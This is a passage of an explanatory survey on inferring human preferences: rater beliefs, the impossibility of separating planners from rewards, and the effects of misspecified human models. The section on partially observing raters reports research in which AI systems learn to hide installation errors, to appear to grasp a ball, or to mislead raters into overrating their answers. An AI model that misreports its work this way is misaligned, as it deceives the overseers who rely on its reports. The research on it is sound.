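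This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held them, because nobody knows what the players believed. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which could help any player. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know how the world works and still plan with a simpler picture of it.

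*Inverse rational control* estimates rewards and beliefs together by restricting the form of both. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for neuroscience experiments in which an animal moves through a virtual landscape to catch a "firefly". The firefly flashes briefly, then disappears, and the animal has to steer to where it was by watching the ground go past. The animal gets a reward if it stops close enough.

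The researchers describe a family of such tasks with a few numbers that specify how movement works, how noisy the animal's senses are and what it finds rewarding. They assume the animal chooses the best action for one task in the family, which may not be the task it actually faces. They use deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network that can act well in any of these tasks. They then search for the task that makes the observed movements most probable. Because they can't see what the animal saw, they average over many possible sequences of noisy observations.

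For a simulated animal, 500 fireflies were enough to recover the numbers closely. The umbrella problem remains, but here the method has to fit behaviour on hundreds of different trials with only a few numbers. If it could choose a reward and belief freely for each state, too many combinations would fit. The simulated animal belonged to the family of models the learner searched, though, and Kwon and colleagues left tests on real animals for later. If a real animal updates its beliefs in a way that no model in the family does, the method will still return the closest model.

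People can also be wrong about what a machine can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up, and take the good tea leaves from the top of the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders. If it ignores the plan and only makes tea, it will use the stale leaves within reach. In the paper's approach, the robot instead works out how the kitchen would have looked after the plan if the person's beliefs about the robot had been true. Whatever the person wants must be part of that result, which includes good tea but also a ladder by the cupboard. The robot then asks questions to find out which parts matter, and looks for its own way to achieve them.

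### Raters who see only part of what happened

Beliefs matter in the same way when people rate the work of AI systems. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it had grasped the ball and rewarded it, so it learned to put itself in front of the ball. In a 2024 study that they also cite, language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating answers and programs.

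Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when the learner ignores this. A rater who sees observations o assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of events s that could have produced them. If G(s) is the true value of a sequence, the rater scores the observations at

G̅(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

and chooses between two sets of observations by the Boltzmann-rational rule, using these scores. A learner that assumes the rater saw everything takes G̅ for the true value.

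In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and raters see only a log. The assistant can install a package normally, install it while hiding any error messages, or skip it. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with visible errors −5, a failure with hidden errors −6, and skipping 0. (These numbers are for illustration.) After a hidden failure, the log doesn't mention the package, just as if the assistant had skipped it. Raters who see such a log think that each explanation is equally likely, so they score it at −3. If installation succeeds half the time, the options compare like this:

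| What the assistant does | True average value | Average score from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −3 |

Training on these scores teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better than the best policy because raters overestimate the assistant's performance more.

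More suspicious raters would prevent this but could cause a different problem. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and raters who see nothing about the package are 90% sure that the assistant hid a failure. Skipping is the best choice, but raters score it at −5.4. Installing normally is worth −3.9 and they score it correctly, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value so that people won't underestimate it. Lang and colleagues compare the assistant to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting with their adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

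They prove that these are the only two possibilities if what raters see depends only on what happened. A policy that looks best to raters but isn't must show at least one of them when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

A learner that knows the raters' beliefs can do better, but it may still be unable to work out what they want. Two value functions lead to the same feedback if the average difference between them, under the raters' beliefs, is the same constant for everything the raters might see. For example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors. If raters think the two cases are equally likely, the learner could add 100 to the value of one case and subtract 100 from the other without changing any score. Some value functions that fit the feedback therefore still favour hiding errors.

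Lang and colleagues used simulated raters to test a learner that knew the raters' beliefs, in four settings where the usual method failed. The learner found the best policy in three of them but still hid errors in the fourth. In one of the three successes, the feedback didn't determine the right values, and the researchers attributed that result to luck.

Real raters' beliefs are known only approximately at best. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback determines the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But their upper bound on the error grows as the raters' beliefs get closer to ones that would leave the values ambiguous.

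### Thinking in features

Lang and Forré suggest that people think in features, such as whether a piece of code works and whether it is simple. This seems more realistic than supposing that raters assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. In their model, the value of an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. A rater's score is the same sum, but with the features the rater thinks are present.

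In one example, a child rates four stories that contain different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The child's ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations with four unknowns. The only solution is that the child likes non-linear stories (2) and scary ones (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

In another example, a person rates code samples, one of which has a security flaw they don't notice. If they don't notice a flaw in any of the other samples either, their scores can't depend on how they feel about flaws, so the learner can't rule out that the person likes flaws. Adding a sample with a flaw they do notice solves the problem, even though they still misjudge the first sample.

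To infer a rater's values correctly, the learner has to know which flaws the rater missed. Suppose a rater values working code at 3 and a flaw at −10, and scores two working samples that each have one flaw. The rater notices the flaw in the first sample and scores it −7, but misses the flaw in the second and scores it 3. A learner that assumes the rater noticed both flaws has to explain very different scores for two equally flawed samples. If other samples show that working code is worth 3, the learner's best compromise is to value a flaw at −5, which is half as bad as the rater thinks it is.

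Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the values if the features of every possible output are weighted sums of the features that raters believe they saw. If the values are not restricted in advance, this condition is also necessary.

Nobody has a list of the features that people use. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a richer model instead, if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can, and if the feedback still determines the values under it. The second condition gets harder to meet as the model gets richer, because a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models but haven't tested the idea.

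### Raters who guess what happens next

A rater who sees everything can still have false beliefs about the future. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The robot takes one step left to the edge of the grid in the first clip and two steps towards the treasure in the second. Each step gives a reward of −1. Most people would prefer the second clip, but someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, may prefer the first.

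A learner could assume that people score such clips in one of three ways:

- *Partial return* adds up the rewards within the clip. It implies that everyone prefers the shorter clip, whatever they believe.
- *Cumulative advantage* adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available. If the learner knows that the robot can't leave the grid and assumes that the person knows this too, it will infer that they value the left edge for itself.
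- *Bootstrapped return* adds up the rewards within the clip and then adds V, the person's own estimate of what will follow from the last state. The learner infers V along with the rewards, and V can be wrong.

The third option lets the learner correctly attribute the mistake to V, by giving the left edge a high V and no reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, if rewards and values of V fit all of a person's comparisons, the rewards rank all possible long-run futures as the person does. The first is that some reward function captures this ranking. The second is that the person judges each clip by imagining how it continues, using the same picture of the future for every clip. That picture can be inaccurate, but the person has to believe that a clip has no permanent effect on how often the robot visits each state.

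The person can now compare clips that end in the same place. They expect the same things to happen after either clip, so those expectations cancel out and only the rewards along the way can explain their choice. The umbrella owner never faces such a choice, so no amount of observation could separate their beliefs from their values.

Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them thought the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test excluded comparisons between clips that ended in the same place. When they used only those comparisons, the learner needed fewer.

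The table shows whether each learner would infer suitable rewards from unlimited comparisons. In the middle row, the learner knows how the environment works.

| How the person scores clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
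| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The later paper on treating means as ends describes how badly things can go in the bottom-left cell of this table. Its example is an agent stuck at the top of a ladder.

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions, but real raters may not predict the future in the same way for every clip. If a robot makes a clever move, a person may conclude that it is clever and expect more from it afterwards. Two clips with the same ending would then lead to different expectations, which would no longer cancel out when the clips are compared, and the learner would infer that the person values the clever move for its own sake.

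## Different planning flaws and values that produce the same behaviour

A learner that doesn't know how someone plans has the same problem as one that doesn't know what they believe. Suppose a woman smokes whenever she is at a bar and never at home. She may dislike smoking but copy her friends, or she may like smoking but have some quirk that makes her choose badly when alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner with no assumptions about planning can't infer anything about what a person wants. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

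### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy, and they count the person's false beliefs as part of p. A pair (p, R) fits a person's policy π if p(R) = π. The learner already knows π for every state, so it can predict the person perfectly and has nothing left to learn from watching them.

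Any reward function R can explain a person's observed policy π if it is paired with a suitable planner. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it gets. Then p(R) = π. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to smoke all the time, never, or only on Tuesdays.

After a road was rerouted, watching the driver in this second environment revealed more about their rewards, but only because the learner knew how the driver planned. If the learner doesn't know this, a second environment may not help, because a planner that ignores rewards can have a fixed response for that environment too.

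The table gives five explanations of the smoker. The first is one that most people would find sensible.

| Planner | Reward function | What would be best for her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action at home, copies friends at the bar | −1 for smoking anywhere | Never smoking |
| *Indifferent*: ignores the reward function | 0 for everything | Anything |
| *Greedy*: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for smoking at the bar and for not smoking at home | What she does now |
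| *Anti-greedy*: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for smoking at the bar and for not smoking at home | Smoking only at home |
| Takes the worst action at home, copies friends at the bar | 1 for smoking anywhere | Always smoking |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three *degenerate*. The greedy one only restates what a person does, like the reward that Rawat and Rust copy from her choices.

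The last explanation reverses the first. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function before passing it to p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. Behaviour that fits a person who pursues R with a flawed planner p therefore also fits a person who wants the exact opposite, −R, and plans with −p.

### What ignorance can cost

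An assistant that can't rule out any reward function might still look for a policy that does fairly well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show how little this can achieve. The theorem is about *regret*, how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy.

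Suppose the assistant's policy earns v under a reward function R, while the best policy earns M and the worst earns m. Its regret is M − v. Under −R, the same policy earns −v and the best policy earns −m, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. M − m is also the worst policy's regret under R. Choosing the R that makes M − m as large as possible therefore proves the theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

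*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this kind of limit with two states. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it stays in one state, it may get no reward. Alternating between them guarantees half the maximum reward, and no policy has a better worst case.

Everitt and colleagues considered machines that receive false reward signals. They imagine a house robot whose reward sensor shows the maximum when the robot stands in the shower. The shower may have broken the sensor, but if the sensor could be wrong anywhere, the robot has just as much reason to distrust the reward it gets for baking cakes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the unreliable signal is the person's behaviour.

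The bound describes only the worst case. A learner that assigned higher probability to some reward functions than to others could do better on average, but those probabilities would need a justification.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

One possible reason to prefer one explanation over another is that it is simpler. Someone who has seen the sun rise every day can't rule out that it will stop on Thursday, but "it rises every day" is a shorter rule than "it rises every day until Thursday". Researchers often get around impossibility results like this one by giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability.

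Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its *description length* (also called Kolmogorov complexity), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In the usual prior based on description length, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability.

The degenerate explanations are short by this measure because a small program can build them from any other explanation. The program runs the planner on the reward function to get the policy π. With a few more lines, it can use π to build either an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Suppose the shortest explanation of a person takes 10,000 bits and each conversion takes at most 100. Then each degenerate explanation takes at most 10,100 bits, and the limit of 100 extra bits is the same however complicated the person is.

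These lengths depend on the programming language. The difference in lengths between any two languages has a limit, but that limit can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the smoker is a single symbol and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results for "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions and the reversal add at most c bits, for some c that seems small enough. The dependence on language doesn't give the learner any new evidence, because we would have to know already which explanation is sensible to choose a language that favours it.

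Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy explanation, which has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers, but not the indifferent planner, which runs the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate explanations, but would still allow a mixture that ignores rewards at the bar and is greedy at home.

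### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate explanations are within c bits of the shortest explanation, and that reversing an explanation changes its length by at most c bits. This doesn't yet show that a learner would choose a degenerate explanation. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, a learner that preferred simplicity might choose it with confidence, because a difference of just 20 bits makes the shorter explanation about a million times as probable as the longer one.

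They therefore add a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. They give three arguments for it:

- Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify the size of every such effect.
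- Judgements about rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values for a very long time and haven't found one.

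These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long, but the conjecture is that some degenerate explanation is much shorter. Every degenerate explanation contains the policy, so it can't be shorter than the policy's shortest description, which might itself use wants and flaws to predict behaviour. Suppose "she avoids smoking but copies her friends at the bar" takes 200 bits, and no shorter program predicts what she does. If the indifferent explanation then takes 220 bits, the sensible one is about a million times as probable. But if a program that doesn't mention wants predicts the same behaviour in 150 bits, the indifferent explanation might take 170, making it about a billion times as probable as the sensible one.

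Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also includes how badly they are choosing in every state, which seems to be a lot of extra information. But if the shortest way to predict someone is to model their wants and flaws, that model already contains this information, so including it adds no length. Nobody knows whether this is the shortest way, which depends on how people work.

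The reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that picks the smallest number in a list is as short as one that picks the largest, so a learner who favours simple explanations has little reason to think a person maximizes R rather than minimizes −R. If the two explanations differ in length by at most 5 bits, their simplicity can't favour either by more than 32 to 1. More observations wouldn't change these odds.

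For prediction, the reversed explanation is just the original in different notation. Similarly, in physics, nobody can refute a theory in which angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this makes no practical difference in physics, because both theories give the same predictions. But an assistant uses a reward function to decide what to bring about, so the choice of explanation determines whether it tries to increase or decrease the same quantity.

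### Values, facts and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of a point made by the philosopher David Hume, that no set of facts about what *is* implies a conclusion about what *ought* to be without some further assumption. In their version, the person's behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. The probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners,

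P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and the learner can't calculate it without deciding first how probable each planner is.

The comparison with Hume is loose, since what the smoker wants is arguably a fact about her mind. It fits better when an assistant has to act. Treating her cigarette at the bar as a mistake means judging that she would have done better not to smoke it, and a record of everything she has smoked doesn't contain that judgement.

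The AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without a theorem. In what he called the "easy" version of the problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what this person wants. He thought even this version was wide open.

A perfect model of a person's behaviour lets a machine copy them, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the machine has to identify those mistakes and leave them out, so the model of mistakes is, as Christiano put it, "the main affair". Machine learning usually improves a model by checking its predictions, but this can't separate good decisions from bad ones, because a model that predicts well has to reproduce both.

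Christiano accepted that simple models of error work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. A learner could instead try to find out what the human brain is optimising. Christiano thought the most likely principled answer was something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hopes to learn.

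### Looking inside the head

A learner that could see how a person's brain works, and not only how the person responds, might be able to rule out the degenerate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where this would help. A woman playing poker against Bob holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. She may instead want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

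If we could see that her decision depends on the cards and that she calls when she thinks her chance of winning is above a half, we would conclude that she wants the money. If we could see that it depends on Bob's manner and that she calls when she thinks her chance is below a half, we would conclude that she wants Bob. But to see either, we have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents her estimated chance of winning.

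A later post, *Learning human preferences*, develops this reply. Given a complete wiring diagram of someone's brain with no names on the parts, we could label one part "beliefs" and another "preferences", or swap the labels. We could also treat both parts as wires that carry information to an "action selector" that makes all the decisions, which is the indifferent planner again. That labelling is even simpler because it has fewer boundaries between parts. The post suggests adding assumptions to rule out such labellings, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

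Even when we know an agent's whole program, there can be several natural interpretations of what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent programmed only to press the left button until an outsider flips a switch, then the right button until the outsider flips it again, and so on. The agent may like the left button, in which case the switch overrides its preference. It may like the right button, in which case the switch frees it to act on its preference. Or the switch may change which button it likes. An advert that gets someone to buy a product is similarly ambiguous, because it may have informed them, manipulated them or changed their tastes.

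One commenter replied that the example leaves out too much. If flipping the switch made a real creature less likely to survive and reproduce, we would have reason to think that it had damaged the creature rather than liberated it. This would be new evidence, but it is relevant to what the creature wants only if we assume that healthy creatures usually want what helps them survive.

A comment on *Learning human preferences* gives a better reason for optimism. When two hockey teams switch ends, the simplest way to describe how everyone's movements change is that each team now attacks the other goal. If separating aims from methods makes behaviour easier to describe, the sensible explanation may be closer to the shortest one than Armstrong and Mindermann suppose. The post's author agreed that this was worth testing. If correct, the argument would count against the conjecture but not against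 the reversal, because we could also describe each team as trying very badly to protect the goal it attacks.

### More tasks and a few obvious rules

The indifferent planner looks absurd partly because it follows a single fixed policy. Real people adapt when their circumstances change, and presumably use much the same method of planning when they do. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. Combined with a preference for simple planners, this assumption can rule out some of the odder explanations. They note that it is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different tasks.

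Observing someone in more tasks helps the learner only if it assumes that they plan the same way in each. Even then, the learner can't rule out the reverse explanation. If someone plans perfectly in every task, their behaviour also fits a person who always does as badly as possible and wants the opposite of what they seem to want. Shah and colleagues conclude that the learner also needs either to assume that people are close to optimal or to know what they want in some of the tasks. They use these assumptions to learn planners from data.

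We could also favour planners that do well with most reward functions they might receive. That would count against the indifferent planner and any planner that looks for the worst action. But this assumes that people are generally good at getting what they want.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that assumptions of this kind are so obvious that the theorem hardly matters. The reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. In the reader's view, that was enough to reject the idea that they wanted to be stabbed or didn't care.

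Armstrong replied that any particular explanation is easy to reject, but a huge number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. By the time we had added enough examples to rule them all out, we would have written the sensible explanation ourselves. The knife alone rules out very little without an assumption such as "people do better than chance at getting what they want", and even that could be wrong. Another commenter asked whether a machine should conclude that people want a terrible future if human activity turned out to make one more likely than random actions would.

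The two sides are closer than they seem. The reader accepted that the learner needs assumptions, and Armstrong said the aim was to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to abandon it. They disagreed about how many assumptions the learner needs, and nobody in the exchange had written out a full set and tested it.

### Why people agree about mistakes

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, many people who watched a walker stop for a donut attributed the stop to temptation. If the theorem is right, how do people make these inferences?

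Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and didn't come from observing behaviour. These assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, are about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. *Learning human preferences* gives examples such as "this behaviour shows a bias" and "red faces and shouting denotes anger".

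People need not be born with all of these assumptions. They may learn some from their own experience of wanting things and failing to get them, which is evidence that a learner watching from outside doesn't have. The theorem implies only that behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to infer what someone wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann use people's disagreements to argue that sensible explanations are complex, and people's agreement to argue that they share assumptions. These arguments are compatible because people can agree about the knife and the sandwich and still disagree about gambles. Shared assumptions are therefore a good guide in easy cases, but a much weaker one where people most need help telling their mistakes from their values.

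Engineers already rely on such assumptions, often without noticing. Suppose a company wants to show its users less clickbait, which is posts that people click on but wouldn't want to see if they thought about it. Clicks alone can't identify these posts, because people also click on posts they value. So the company's staff label some examples, train a classifier on them and correct its errors. The labels add new information, but only about which clicks the staff regard as mistakes. If users disagree, more labels from the same staff will only make the classifier match the staff's view more closely.

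## Errors in the inferred preferences when the model of the person is wrong

To infer what people want, a learner has to assume something about how they plan, and no assumption we can write down will be exactly right. A learner's model of a person is *misspecified* when the model does not include the person's actual way of planning or actual beliefs.

Misspecification is different from ambiguity, where several answers fit the same choices. For example, the jobseeker applies for half of the jobs they see because they think they have a 10% chance of getting each one, when the true chance is 50%. A learner whose model includes both beliefs can't determine whether applying has a disutility of 1 or 5 for the jobseeker. If it starts by giving the two values equal probability, they will still be equally probable after years of observations.

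Suppose the learner assumes that the jobseeker knows the true chance. Such a jobseeker would apply for 98% of the jobs if each application cost 1. Each pair of jobs, one applied for and one not, therefore favours a cost of 5 over a cost of 1 by about 14 to 1. After ten jobs, the learner favours the wrong cost by more than 500,000 to 1.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts what they do on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong scores 98%. If we choose between the models by their predictions, we choose the one that is wrong about the person's values.

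One reply is that a learner that understood the goal might also predict finer details, such as which parts of the task the person does most carefully. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point out that similar hopes have failed. Linguists expected models based on the tree structure of sentences to predict the next word best, but models that treated text as a simple chain of words did better.

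In another simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last one. Working lowers her utility by 1, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumes she plans well apart from random noise is very confident that finishing is worth less than 1 to her. When she finally does the work, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because it now attributes her choices on all nine days to noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

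If the records had stopped on day six, the first learner would have remained confident in the wrong conclusion. Real records often stop early. Many websites have short records of many people, and even the long records mostly cover what people do online. They may show a student reading course notes, but not the exam or the internship the student got by passing it.

A learner can also infer the wrong preferences by treating involuntary behavior as a choice. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, software that labels every movement as a choice will treat the blow as evidence of the pilot's values. Software that treats forgetting as a choice may infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords wants to reset them.

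### Which differences do no harm

Some errors in the model don't matter. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which ones, extending their results from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Let f be the planner that the learner assumes and g the person's real planner. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*). We then have to decide when R is close enough to R*. We could require only that they have the same best policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. For either standard, f is *robust* to misspecification with g if:

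- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are close enough
- f can produce every policy that g can produce
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are close enough, so the learner would succeed if its model were right
- f and g are different

Skalse and Abate prove that, when the third condition holds, f is robust to a different planner g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R, where t replaces each reward function with one that is close enough. So the real person has to act exactly as the assumed kind of person would with an equivalent reward function. The table shows what this means for the three standard planners.

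| Planner the learner assumes | What the real person must do for the learner to find the best policies | What the real person must do for the learner to rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | Match the model exactly | Not possible in general, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Take every action sometimes, and the best actions most often, in every state | Follow the same rule, with any β |
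| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Follow the same rule, with any weight on randomness |

If we only want to find the best policies, we can use the Boltzmann-rational model whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow, as long as π(a | s) is above 0 for every action and highest for the actions with the highest Q(s, a). The smoker who wants to quit doesn't meet the second condition, because their most common action is the wrong one.

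Ranking all policies is harder than finding the best one. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 60% of mornings, cycles on 30% and takes the train on 10%, although the train suits them better than cycling. The learner correctly infers that the bus is best, but it will recommend cycling when the bus drivers go on strike. The ranking can also be wrong if the person chooses more carefully in some states than in others, because β has to be the same in every state.

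Even the two standard softmax models aren't interchangeable. Suppose one road leads to a restaurant worth 1 and another leads to a square with four cafés worth 0.5 each. The restaurant is the best choice. But a person who plans by maximum entropy with β = γ = 1 also values having several options, so the square is worth 0.5 + ln 4, or 1.89, to them, and they go there 71% of the time. A learner that assumes this person is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the square is better than the restaurant.

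### Small deviations and wrong discount factors

To study small errors, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions. They remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, scale the results to the same size and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that using one reward function in place of the other makes the outcome only slightly worse, relative to the range of possible outcomes.

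Even if a person always acts almost as the model predicts, the inferred reward function can be far from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that a policy within δ of the prediction guarantees an inferred reward within ε of the truth if and only if reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. No planner whose policy changes smoothly with the reward function meets this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is.

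Suppose the bus is better than the train by only 0.02. With β = 1, the commuter should take it on 50.5% of mornings. If they take it on 49.5% instead, the learner infers that the train is better, which is an error of 1, the largest possible.

The proof uses only people like this, who barely care about any outcome, and Skalse and Abate suggest that we could exclude the reward functions of such people. If β is known, the mistake makes each trip only 0.02 worse for the commuter. The mistake matters more if β is unknown, because someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly also splits their trips almost evenly.

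A wrong discount factor causes errors even when people have strong preferences. If the learner's γ differs at all from the person's, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5, unless actions never affect what happens next. Suppose we measure the error with a γ that isn't the person's. Some pairs of reward functions are then a distance of 1 apart, even though they would make this person behave identically. The learner gives the same answer for both, and that answer can't be closer than 0.5 to each of them. If we use the person's own γ instead, the learner's γ is the one that differs, and the reward functions that fit its model can be just as far apart.

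The same result holds when the transition probabilities are wrong. Skalse and Abate had already concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

These results describe worst cases, as do Skalse and Abate's results on ambiguity. A learner that considers only a few plausible reward functions may do much better.

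### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that knows the form of the reward function and has to infer only a few numbers, θ. They first show that if actions can vary continuously, then for any dataset there is a person who differs arbitrarily little from the learner's model but whose true θ is far from what the learner infers.

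In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. This person prefers low numbers but is also strongly attracted to a tiny interval next to 1. The learner observes a single choice, which falls in that interval, and infers that the person prefers high numbers. Such a choice is extremely unlikely. If the interval is a trillionth wide and the attraction makes numbers there a billion times as likely, the person still picks one of them less than once in a thousand tries.

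Hong and colleagues then give a condition that rules out such cases. The logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again later. The average squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × D

where D measures how far the learner's model is from the person's behaviour. It is the average, over the states the person visits, of Σ π(a | s) ln(π(a | s)/π′(a | s)), where π is the person's policy and π′ is the policy that the model predicts for the true θ.

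With plenty of data, the true θ fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by exactly D. The learner's choice can't fit better than a perfect model, so its fit is better than the true θ's by at most D. Let x be the distance between the learner's choice and the true θ. Because of the curvature, moving that far from the learner's choice worsens the fit by at least cx²/2. This can't exceed D, so x² is at most 2D/c.

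For example, suppose the bus is better than the train by 1.10. Under the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1, the commuter would take the bus on 75% of mornings, but they take it on 80%. D is 0.007. If the difference in value is never more than 3, c is 0.045, and the error is at most 0.56. The learner infers a difference of 1.39, so the actual error is 0.29.

The condition fails in some ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move when θ is low or high, but not in between. Even when the condition holds, the limit can be too loose to help. They show that when the model has the wrong discount factor γ, D is at most a multiple of the error in γ. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a true γ of 0.98 that the learner takes to be 0.97, this limit is 500. For comparison, D is 0.69 when the model gives two actions equal probability and the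 person always takes the same one.

Experimental results are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip, and found that the errors in the inferred reward were small when the model was close to the person's behaviour.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander and had the learner infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gave the learner various mixtures of this network and a near-perfect player as its model of the person. The more the model resembled the real players, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

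This test was fairly easy because only one number was unknown and every imperfect model was partly right. A model in which the crashes had some other cause might have done worse.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that the data point to a single reward function, which is rarely true, and for leaving it unclear when the curvature condition holds. They also object to measuring errors in θ directly, since doubling every reward changes θ but not the best policy. The two sets of results are compatible. A slightly wrong model may cause only small errors when the task is just to find a landing pad, but this isn't assured when the researcher puts few limits on what a person might value.

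### What an irrational person can reveal

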